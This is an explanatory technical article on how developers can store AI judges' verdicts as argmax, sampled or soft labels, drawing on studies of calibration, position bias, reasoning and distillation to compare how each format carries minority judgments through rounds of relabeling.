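# Soft, sampled and argmax labels from AI judges across relabeling rounds

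## What a judge's verdict is and three ways to record it

An AI judge is a language model that rates, compares or classifies text, producing labels that developers use in place of human ratings. Developers use these judges to score chatbots, filter harmful content and produce training data for other models, including the next judge. For each item, the judge assigns a probability to every permitted verdict. Before training a model on these judgments, developers must choose whether to record only the most probable verdict, one verdict sampled according to the probabilities, or all the probabilities. The choice matters little when the judge is nearly certain, but it matters more when a second verdict has a sizeable share of the probability, and more still when the model trained on the labels goes on to label the next batch.

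### From a contested item to a distribution

Two forms of judging task are common. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls them single output grading and pairwise comparison. In single output grading, the judge rates one response for a property such as toxicity. A typical safety prompt, reproduced in *Jagged Judges* (2026), contains a policy, a user's request and a chatbot's response, and ends with an instruction to classify the response as "safe" or "unsafe". In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses.

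*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for which OpenAI researchers asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from a chatbot on value-laden questions. In one prompt, a manager writes that women are too emotional for leadership roles and asks how to avoid hiring them, legally, without getting sued. The criteria that drew positive ratings include a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds the user, which are hard to combine. Suppose response A declines to help and tells the manager that the plan is wrong, while response B declines and sets out the legal penalties without moralizing. Careful people could differ over which is better.

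The judge receives the prompt, both responses and an instruction to answer "A" or "B". A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Only the logits of the permitted verdicts matter here. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give it in this form, where $z_i$ is the logit of verdict $i$:

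$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The resulting probabilities are the verdict distribution. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. If the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 0.85, the softmax at $T=1$ gives A about 70% and B about 30%. Halving the temperature sharpens this to roughly 84/16, and doubling it flattens it to 60/40. Dividing the logits by $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. As $T$ approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%. No temperature above zero changes which verdict is most likely.

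Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability. With two verdicts, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. The 70/30 distribution has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so by this measure it is much closer to a coin flip than to certainty.

The available verdicts affect what a distribution can express. *Jagged Judges* also includes a five-point safety scale whose middle rating covers responses where a reasonable reviewer could see arguments for both classifications. A judge could put all its probability on that rating, for an entropy of zero, and still have marked the item as contested. Guerdan and colleagues similarly recommend adding a "Maybe" option to yes/no tasks for raters who find both answers reasonable. Most of what follows concerns tasks with two verdicts and no middle one, where only the probabilities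 can show the judge's doubt.

### Three labels for the same judgment

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) report in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that most earlier work with AI judges used only the text output, either the most likely token or a sampled one, which discards most of the distribution. They found that averaging over the whole distribution beat taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. This suggests that the discarded part holds information, although the comparisons tested ways of reading a judge's scores, not of training on them.

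Suppose a developer has 1,000 response pairs much like the hiring pair, and the judge assigns 70% probability to A and 30% to B for each one.

An **argmax label** is the single most likely verdict, stored as if it were certain. All 1,000 pairs get an A, so the file is identical to the one a judge would have produced if it had put 99% probability on A.

A **sampled label** is one verdict drawn at random from the distribution. Each pair has a 30% chance of getting a B, so the file holds about 300 Bs, with a 95% range of roughly 270 to 330. The developer can draw each verdict once and reuse it throughout training (a frozen sample) or draw a new one on each pass through the data (a resampled label). With resampling, a pair labeled A on one pass may be labeled B on the next. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) resample labels from distributions of human votes.

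A **soft label** is the whole distribution. Every pair gets 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and training penalizes the new judge by

$$-0.7\log q_A - 0.3\log q_B$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the new judge's own probabilities for that pair. With an argmax or sampled label the penalty has only one term, the negative logarithm of the probability for the stored verdict.

| Label | Stored for one pair | B across 1,000 pairs | Entropy of one stored label |
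|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | A | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen sample | A or B, fixed | about 300 | 0 |
| Resampled | A or B, redrawn each pass | about 300 per pass | 0 on any one pass |
| Soft | 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B | 0.3 on every pair, 300 in total | 0.88 bits |

### Doubt about an item, share of the dataset

As the last two columns of the table show, frozen samples preserve the 30% share of B verdicts across the dataset but lose the entropy, which measures the judge's uncertainty on each pair. Each row of the file contains only an A or a B, with no record of that uncertainty.

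In a second set of 1,000 pairs, the judge is certain of A on 700 and certain of B on the other 300. Frozen samples from this set contain 300 B labels, about as many as those from the contested set, so the counts alone can't show whether the judge was torn on every pair or sure on every pair. Soft labels distinguish the two cases, because they are all 0.7s and 0.3s in the contested set and all ones and zeros in the second. Argmax labels keep the 300 B verdicts in the second set but record no B verdicts in the contested set, where B was the less likely verdict on every pair.

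The next judge can sometimes recover the uncertainty lost through frozen sampling. When near-identical pairs have a mix of A and B labels, the next judge can't predict each label from the input, so it fits the data best by giving both labels some probability. An unusual item has no close neighbours to provide this mix.

A control experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shows an extreme case of what happens when a dataset keeps its overall label shares but loses their link to individual items. They trained image classifiers on photographs in ten categories, where each photograph had a distribution of votes from many human annotators. In the control, they shuffled these distributions among the photographs before drawing labels. The dataset kept the same set of distributions, but a photograph of a ship might now have the votes for a frog. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing, compared with 87%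 when each photograph kept its own distribution. Sampling is far milder than shuffling, because each sampled label still comes from its own item's distribution. Even so, a developer who checks only that B's share is still 30% after relabeling could miss that the B labels are on the wrong items.

### The relabeling round

A relabeling round is one cycle in which a judge labels data, a new judge learns from the labels, and the new judge takes over the labeling. Step by step:

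1. Developers assemble items, each a prompt with one response or two.
2. The current judge produces a verdict distribution for every item.
3. The developers turn each distribution into an argmax, sampled or soft label.
4. They train a new judge on those labels, often starting from the old judge's weights.
5. The new judge replaces the old one and labels the next batch, or the same items again.

The label format comes in only at step 3. From step 4 on, the new judge learns the old judge's opinion only from what the developers stored, apart from anything it inherits in its starting weights.

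In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a loop of this kind for a judge of answers about images. They built pairs in which they could presume one response was better, for instance by planting errors in a copy of an image description. The judge from the previous round compared each pair several times, in both orders, and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the judgments that picked the presumed better response, fine-tuned the judge on them, and repeated the cycle. After four iterations, accuracy on one benchmark had risen from 0.383 to 0.538. Unlike a bare relabeling round, this method checks each verdict against the presumed better response. It deliberately discards every dissenting verdict, which is sensible when someone has planted a mistake, but the hiring pair has no planted mistake to filter by.

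Reusing a judge costs less than going back to people for new labels. Lin and colleagues add that human preference labels go out of date as models improve, and *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems write text faster than humans can review it. A judge that already works is available at any hour and needs no stronger model to teach it. *RecurSE* takes reuse further than a relabeling round does. A copy of the current judge grades the judge's reasoning, and the grade serves as the reward in training. This raised a 9-billion-parameter judge's score on a human-verified test by 12.9 points. The method still needed human labels, but fewer of them, and for checking the judge rather than training it. The researchers used the test, a set of 100 prompts, to decide when to stop, because past a certain point further training on self-produced rewards makes the judge worse on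 unfamiliar material.

### Where the 30% comes from

So far the 30% on B has passed for something worth keeping. Whether it is depends on its cause.

Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret an item, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a single choice on someone who finds two options reasonable. Their model starts with the share of people who would, on careful reading, endorse each set of options. It then applies a table of error rates, followed by a table of how people choose when they endorse more than one option. Very different populations can produce the same votes. A 70/30 split between A and B can arise because 30% of people sincerely prefer B, because 40% accept only A while 60% find both responses fine and flip a coin, or because everybody prefers A but three answers in ten are lapses.

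An AI judge adds errors of its own. Some judges favour whichever response comes first in the prompt, so part of the probability a judge assigns to B may reflect only B's position. Lin and colleagues ran both orders for this reason.

There is good evidence that much disagreement on safety and conduct is real. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI judges check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. In one case, a chatbot declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge accepted the refusal because the rules allow polite pushback in the user's own interest. Another counted it as a violation because the rules allow users to have their own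 material transformed. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differing interpretations like these rather than oversight.

Other cases are hard to classify. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one judge, unlike the others, marked most responses in a misuse category as unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice in regulated domains. This could be a defect in the judge or a strict position that many professionals would share. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between people's rankings of responses and those of a model applying the company's rules. Some of the remaining gap reflects people wanting different things, and some may reflect the model's reading of vague rules, but the 80% figure does not show how much comes from each.

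Human data has the same problem. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings from 104 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations. Just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", though these overall shares don't show how divided people were on any one conversation. On 30% of the conversations, an expert's label was "unsafe" while the crowd's majority said "safe". An argmax label from the crowd would have lost the expert's view on all of them. Yet the researchers concede that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design. They did identify 19 careless raters, who rated suspiciously fast or gave the same answer on every conversation.

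A label records none of that evidence, so a 0.3 looks the same whether it reflects three people in ten choosing B or a bad habit of the judge. Soft labels keep the 0.3, sampled labels turn it into about 300 Bs, and argmax labels remove it. Removing it helps if the 30% was error and loses real information if it was not. Checking whether the judge is calibrated, meaning that its 30% matches how often people choose B, requires human ratings from outside the loop.

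## Getting a usable distribution out of the judge

A labeler can get a verdict distribution by reading the probabilities of the verdict tokens, running the same query many times and counting the verdicts, or asking the judge to write down percentages. These methods often give different numbers for the same pair, and any of those numbers can be far from the share of people who would choose B.

### Reading the verdict tokens

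This method takes the least compute, because the judge processes the prompt once and the labeler reads the token probabilities where the verdict would go. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used it to replace human preferences with AI preferences when training summarizers and chatbots. Their prompt ended in words such as "Preferred Response=". They took the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", applied a softmax to those two alone, and trained on the resulting soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

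A verdict usually has several spellings in a model's vocabulary, such as "A" with and without a space in front, and each is a separate token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that adds them up. For verdicts A and B, with $q(v)$ as the probability of token $v$ and $V_A$ and $V_B$ as the sets of tokens that express each verdict, it is

$$p(A) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_A} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_A} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_B} q(v)}$$

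Suppose the judge gives 0.56 and 0.07 to two spellings of A, and 0.20 and 0.07 to two spellings of B. The sums are 0.63 and 0.27, which rescale to 70/30. Reading only the most likely spelling of each would give 74/26. The remaining 0.10 sits on tokens that express neither verdict, perhaps the first word of a refusal, and rescaling hides it. That remainder is worth storing because a large one means the judge was about to write something other than a verdict. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by forcing the opening words of the answer ("Rating A:") on models they ran themselves. Where the format did not fix the verdict's position, they used the last position where verdict tokens held more than half the probability.

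A distribution over scores depends partly on the rating scale, and long scales cause problems of their own. Commercial interfaces that return token probabilities often return only the 20 most likely. That is normally enough for two verdicts, but when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 99 without reasoning, the score tokens in the top 20 held only 88% to 90% of the probability. With reasoning, GPT-4o also gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to it 0.002, which reflects a bias toward round numbers rather than the quality of the response. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five score ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, and each performed best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

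Whether a labeler can read token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has every logit, but commercial interfaces don't always provide them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the company has withheld token probabilities from its reasoning models since o1-preview. Some later models return them with reasoning switched off. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returns the top 20 at reasoning effort "none", but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini fails. The thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that the list of probabilities comes back empty whenever a developer turns on structured outputs, which force the answer into a fixed format and which a labeler would naturally want to use. On Google's forum, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Gemini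 2.0 Flash rejects the request as unsupported. These are all users' reports about models that have since had successors, and support has come and gone between versions, so it is worth making a test call to the exact model, with the exact settings, before planning to rely on token probabilities.

### Averaging over both orders

Pairwise judging takes two queries per pair, one in each order, because many judges favour a position. Lee and colleagues found that Google's large PaLM 2 model chose the same position after the responses were swapped on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the large model nearly always favoured the first response and the other two the second, so no fixed correction would suit all three. Lee and colleagues averaged the distributions from the two orders.

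On the hiring pair, a judge might give A 85% when A comes first and 55% when it comes second, which averages to 70/30. Averaging removes the lean toward one slot, but it doesn't show whether the judge was uncertain. A judge that always picks the first response with full confidence averages 50/50, the same as a judge that gives 50/50 in both orders. The labeler should therefore keep both readings as well as their mean.

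Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, measure this gap by adding the probabilities the judge gives the second slot in the two runs and subtracting one. The result is zero for an unbiased judge. In the example it is 0.15 + 0.55 − 1 = −0.30, a lean toward the first slot. With token probabilities, the average size of the gap was 0.19 for the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B and 0.34 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gaps of that size are as large as the minority shares a labeler is trying to preserve.

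Even for argmax labels, the judge's distributions from the two presentation orders should be averaged before a verdict is chosen. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, choose between "better", "equal" and "worse". Its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of manually checked preference pairs, was 56.7% when they took the likeliest verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the distributions first. If the two orders give opposite verdicts, combining the verdicts produces a tie, even when the probabilities show that one preference was stronger.

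### How much the spread is worth

In Wang and colleagues' main result, the mean of the judge's distribution beat the most likely verdict (the mode) in 92 of 120 comparisons. They tested four judges on three kinds of prompt, with and without written reasoning. Much of the gain came from ties, so the result is weaker support for keeping the whole distribution than it first appears. On a scale of 1 to 9, two responses can share a most likely score of 7 while their probability-weighted averages are 6.8 and 7.3. Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning produced such ties on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right response on 69% of them. With only two verdicts and probabilities averaged over both response orders, the mean and mode always pick the same winner, so this advantage disappears.

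The accuracy tests also used pairs with an agreed answer. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with several human judgments per pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs with unanimous judgments. Higher accuracy on these pairs shows that the smaller probabilities help to find the better response, but not that a probability of 0.3 corresponds to three people in ten.

They checked that separately on 961 MT-Bench pairs with more than one human judgment, by correlating the spread of the judge's distribution with the spread of the human verdicts. The correlation was between 0.14 and 0.27 in five of the six combinations of judge and prompt type, and about zero in the sixth. Using the full distribution instead of a single value did little to improve the match with the human split on those pairs, though it did help on HelpSteer2, where people had rated single responses from 0 to 4. So an untrained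 judge's spread carries some information about where people disagree, but too little to treat its raw probabilities as the proportions of people who would give each verdict.

### Why a reasoning judge looks certain

Wang and colleagues also measured the spread of the distributions, after converting all scales to run from 0 to 1. The spread was smaller after written reasoning in every case.

| Judge and task | Benchmark | Standard deviation without reasoning | With reasoning |
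|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | RewardBench | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | MT-Bench | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | MT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | RewardBench | 0.318 | 0.215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | MT-Bench | 0.331 | 0.186 |

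For comparison, a 70/30 split between two verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.46, and a 99/1 split has 0.10.

The cause is the order in which the model writes. By the time a reasoning judge reaches the verdict token, its own text is part of the input, and if that text ends with "so response A is better overall", almost all the probability goes to A. The judge has committed before the point where the labeler takes the reading. With $r$ for a chain of reasoning and $x$ for the prompt, the judge's overall probability of A is

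$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, r)$$

After the judge writes one chain of thought $r$, its probability of choosing A, $P(A \mid x, r)$, is usually close to 0 or 1. The uncertainty is in which chain it writes, given by $P(r \mid x)$. If 70% of chains argue for A and 30% for B, a single chain gives probabilities near 99/1 or 1/99, so estimating the 70/30 split requires sampling several chains.

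After a judge writes a chain of thought, its probabilities for the two answers tend to be near 0 or 1, so a labeler who stores them after one randomly drawn chain has in effect stored a sampled label. If the judge wrote its most likely word at every step, the result is close to an argmax label. Lee and colleagues did this with their best prompts, having the model write one explanation at temperature 0 before they read the probabilities of "1" and "2". Anthropic's researchers found the same near-certainty in Constitutional AI, their 2022 method for training on AI feedback, and clamped the probabilities to a middle range.

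Turning reasoning off restores the spread with little compute, and for scoring tasks it often doesn't reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy based on the mean was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small judges that choose between two responses can do much worse without it. Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that many judges became less consistent without written reasoning, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed the same or improved on hard comparisons. In some models, reasoning can't be turned off. *SLMJury* (2026) tested judges that always reason first, and with a limit of 10 tokens they spent them all on reasoning and never gave a verdict. For those judges, the labeler has to sample whole reasoning chains.

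### Repeating the query and counting

Counting sampled verdicts works through any interface because it requires only the final answer. The labeler runs the query $k$ times at a temperature above zero and records the share of each verdict. Temperature 1 samples from the judge's own distribution, and lower temperatures sample from a sharpened version of it. At temperature 0, all the runs should agree, so the shares don't measure how the judge's probability is split among the verdicts.

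Rare verdicts often fail to appear. If a verdict has probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^k$$

If a judge returns a verdict with probability $p$, the probability that the verdict never appears in $k$ independent draws is $(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.05$ and 16 draws, this is $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$. To see the verdict at least once with 95% probability, the labeler needs $(1-p)^k \le 0.05$, which means 59 draws for $p = 0.05$.

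| Probability of the verdict | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 16 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% | 0.3% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 19% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 44% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 85% | 299 |

Across a whole dataset, these errors balance. If B has a 5% probability on each of 1,000 pairs, about 440 pairs would show no B in 16 draws, and the other 560 would show B in about 9% of draws on average, so the overall share stays at 5%. The estimates for individual pairs are less accurate. Even when B's probability is 30%, 16 draws leave a standard error of 11 percentage points, so anywhere from 2 to 8 Bs would be unremarkable.

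The cost rises in proportion to the number of draws. Lee and colleagues put the price of one AI label at $0.06, for two queries with a short explanation at GPT-4's 2023 prices, against $0.67 for a human label. At those prices, sampling 16 chains in each order would cost about $0.91, more than a human label. Prices have changed since, and a labeler can save money by processing the prompt once for all the chains, but the method still gives up much of the AI judge's cost advantage.

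More chains don't necessarily improve the leading verdict either. When Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries in 2023, one chain at temperature 0 agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of pairs. Averaging the distributions from 16 sampled chains gave 76.2% at temperature 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0. Using 4 chains instead of 16 changed the figures by no more than 0.4 points, so the loss came from the temperature. They guessed that higher temperatures produce worse explanations, and in one example the explanation at temperature 1.0 attributed an invented detail to the wrong summary. The test is old, and it provides little evidence about minority judgments because it scored only the leading verdict and used only pairs on which the human rater had been highly confident.

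Li and colleagues later tested the probabilities themselves, comparing the results of several methods with target shares built from ten votes per pair. Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.125 with 10 sampled chains, 0.122 with 30, and 0.116 when the token probabilities were read directly. Chance variation between draws can account for at most 0.025 of the error at 10 chains, so most of it came from the judge's bias, which extra draws can't correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also found little gain past 10 runs for most models, and a tendency toward overconfidence as the number of runs grew. A labeler might therefore use about 10 chains to estimate the balance between common verdicts, and 59 or more only on items where a verdict with a 5% probability matters.

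### Asking for percentages

The third method is to have the judge write its probabilities as text, such as "70% A, 30% B". This takes one query per order and works through every interface. The judge can also reason first without losing the spread, because it can weigh both responses and still end with a split.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities on 490 pairs by grouping similar values and checking how often A won in each group. The average error was 0.12 for stated percentages and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the lowest group, the average token probability for A was 3%, but A won 31% of the time. Stated percentages were also inaccurate in some groups. Where the judge stated about 69%, A won only 46% of the time.

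The written number can also depend heavily on the order of the responses. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B for only a confidence figure, it preferred the same response after a swap on only half the pairs. Having the model reason first raised that to 64%. Token probabilities also sometimes work better than stated percentages. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, found that token probabilities were best at separating a moderator's likely errors from its sound decisions in all six models tested. Stated confidence was still useful, while agreement among sampled answers was weaker.

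The wording of the question matters because a judge's confidence that A is the better response differs from the share of people who would choose A. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which people split 60/40. A model that picks the majority label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of the majority, but it gives no weight to the 40% who chose the other label.

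In one study, models estimated the proportion of annotators who would give a label on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Across 120 matched settings, these estimates were closer to the human split than 10 sampled answers were in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items with strong disagreement. Sampling, however, usually predicted the majority label better. A labeler may therefore do better by sampling to get argmax labels and by asking for proportions to get soft labels.

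Training models to reason made their estimates of the human split worse on contested items. Ni and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in the style of DeepSeek-R1, with conventional chat models built on the same base. On items where the minority held between a third and a half of the votes, the reasoning-trained models came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 settings. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Making the reasoning-trained models think longer rarely helped. But asking the conventional models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of settings on the contested items, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Ni and colleagues suggest that rewarding a single correct answer weakens a model's ability to represent several defensible ones, though they did not test this explanation.

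None of the prompted models did well on the contested items. Averaged over model sizes, they missed the human share by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and prompt. Answering "50%" every time would have missed by at most 17 points, because the human split on these items was always between 50/50 and 67/33. That constant answer would be useless on ordinary data, where most items aren't contested, but the comparison shows that a model's stated 30% can be uninformative unless it is checked against people's labels.

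### When a soft label is nearly an argmax label

Most judges are overconfident. *Safety-Flag* measured this by finding, for each general-purpose model, the temperature that best matched its confidence to its accuracy. A well-calibrated model needs a temperature of 1, but the fitted values ran from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama.

If a calibrated judge would report 70/30 for a pair, its logit gap is 0.85. For the same pair, a judge that needs a temperature of 2.7 has a gap 2.7 times as large, and one that needs 9.0 has a gap 9 times as large.

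| Temperature the judge needs | Raw probabilities for the 70/30 pair | B labels expected from sampling 1,000 such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70 / 30 | 300 |
| 2.7 | 91 / 9 | 92 |
| 9.0 | 99.95 / 0.05 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the file is almost identical to a file of argmax labels even if the labeler stored every probability accurately. Neither soft nor sampled labels can preserve a minority share that the judge has already reduced to almost nothing.

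The usual repair is temperature scaling. The labeler collects human ratings on a held-out set of items, finds the one temperature $T$ at which the judge's probabilities fit those ratings best, and then applies it to every verdict distribution. If $h_i$ is the share of raters who chose A on item $i$, and $q_i(T)$ is the judge's probability of A at temperature $T$, the best $T$ is the one that minimizes

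$$-\sum_i \left[ h_i \log q_i(T) + (1-h_i)\log(1-q_i(T)) \right]$$

Fitting the correction to the share of raters who chose each label, rather than to a single "correct" label per item, makes it target human disagreement instead of the judge's accuracy. The fit should also use the judge's numbers averaged over the two orders, since those will go into the file.

The method takes little compute and can work well, but it needs enough data. Li and colleagues used it to cut the mean squared error of token probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.178 to 0.117 on Qwen-2.5-7B. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted temperatures on only 32 to 64 judgments per task and tested them on hundreds or thousands of others. The fit to the correct answers improved on one task, which checked text for made-up content, and got worse on the other two. On one of those two, the fitted temperature was 0.65,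 which sharpened the judge's probabilities even though they needed no adjustment on the new data.

Temperature scaling also doesn't change how the items rank by the judge's confidence. The pairs on which the judge was most confident stay at the top, including any on which people are evenly split. Scaling can therefore correct a judge that is overconfident by about the same factor everywhere, but not one that is uncertain about the wrong items. The weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found suggest that the second problem is common.

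### Training a judge to give the split

The alternative is to train the judge to report the distribution in the first place. Li and colleagues did this in two ways with the same budget of 50,000 votes. In the first, the model learned from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and practised writing down the share that preferred B. In the second, it saw 50,000 prompts with one vote each, wrote a probability $p$ that B was better, and received the reward

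$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, and it pays best, on average, for the true share. If 30% of voters prefer B, answering 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, while answering 0 earns 0.70. The model never sees the 30% itself, only single votes, and still does best by reporting it.

The second method did better on Gemma-2-9B, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097 for training on ten-vote shares. Li and colleagues attribute this to having ten times as many different prompts. The method also reduced position bias, and for both models the verdict stayed the same on about 90% of pairs when the order was swapped. These results may suggest that, with a fixed budget for ratings, rating many items once can be more useful than rating a few items ten times. The method's advantage over simple temperature scaling was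 smaller than its advantage over untreated judges. On Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling had a mean squared error of 0.084 and a slightly lower calibration error than the second method.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, cast the votes and played a randomly chosen persona for each one. The trained judges therefore learned to match one model's imitation of a population. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on human data, where they agreed with the majority of three raters more often than GPT-4 did (73% for Gemma-2-9B, 66% for GPT-4). But agreement with the majority doesn't measure whether the judges predicted the minority's share correctly.

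Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge directly on human label distributions. Their objective penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the judge's distribution is from the human one, and adds a cross-entropy term to keep training stable. Few items have many raters, so the human shares are noisy. With ten raters, the estimate of a true 30% share has a standard error of 14 points, and with three raters the only possible shares are 0, 33%, 67% and 100%. They therefore use adversarial training to keep the judge from fitting the noise. They report that their judge aligns better with human judgments than closed commercial models or judges trained on single labels.

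Training on human ratings can also make up for using a much smaller model. Ni and colleagues trained two text classifiers, both much smaller than current language models, on thousands of items with repeated human labels. On contested chatbot answers, the better classifier differed from the human share by 9 points on average, while the best of the prompted language models, which had up to 671 billion parameters, differed by 18. The language models did better on a random selection of the same chatbot answers and on contested hate speech.

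## What the less likely verdicts tell the next model

The main evidence that keeping the probabilities of less likely verdicts in the labels helps the next model comes from distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. A judge that labels data for its successor is a teacher in this sense, but most of the experiments used teachers that classified images or predicted words.

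### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. It may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A label that contains only "BMW" omits this difference.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one trained only on the correct answers made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

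They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, because the teacher had given some probability to 3 on images of other digits that partly resembled one. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, a constant added to that digit's logit, was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student recognized 98.6% of the threes, though they chose that value based on test-set performance. With argmax labels, training would have pushed the logit for 3 down on every image, so nothing would have trained the student to answer 3.

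An AI judge could similarly learn from soft labels to use a harm rating that was never the most likely one for any example in its training data. It would probably give that rating too rarely until someone corrected the rating's offset.

The digit experiments relied on a high temperature because the teacher nearly always gave one answer almost all the probability. At a temperature of 20, odds of a million to one between two answers become two to one, which is enough to affect training. The student was trained at the same temperature and then used at 1, so its final probabilities were not flattened in this way. If a labeler stored the flattened probabilities and trained the next judge on them at temperature 1, that judge would learn to output flattened probabilities. A minority verdict that already has 30% of the probability can affect training without a raised temperature.

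In speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues measured how much data soft labels can save. A model trained on all the data identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. With 3% of the data, a model of the same design got 44.5% right when trained on ordinary labels and 57.0% when trained on soft labels. The soft labels came from a model trained on all the data, so they passed on some of what it had learned from the other 97%. Each stretch of sound also had 14,000 possible labels, far more than the number of verdicts an AI judge can give.

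### What two verdicts leave out

A distribution can show how confident the teacher is in its leading answer, which alternatives it gives substantial probability, and which items resemble one another. Two distributions can show the same confidence but favor different alternatives. Suppose a judge rates two responses on a five-point harm scale, and both get 60% on a rating of 3. The first has another 30% on 4, with 5% each on 2 and 5. The second has 30% on 1, with 5% each on 2 and 4. The two responses have the same argmax label, confidence and entropy, but the first may be seriously harmful and the second harmless. If many other responses have the first pattern, the next judge can also learn what they have in common.

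A two-way preference label can't hold this detail about alternatives. If A has 70%, B must have 30%, so the label holds only one independent number, while a label on a five-point scale holds four. More generally, according to *Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020), the information in a hard label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while the information about how the teacher generalizes grows in proportion to the number of classes.

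They also showed that a teacher trained on two classes can learn distinctions that its two output probabilities don't convey. They sorted ten categories of photographs into two arbitrary groups of five and trained models to predict only the group. A student trained on the group labels was right 89.1% of the time, and ordinary distillation raised this to 90.1%. In a third version, the teacher had to divide each group into five subclasses without subclass labels, with a penalty for neglecting any of them, and the student learned to match the subclass probabilities. This student was 2.3 points more accurate than the one trained on group labels, and about as accurate as one trained on the ten real categories.

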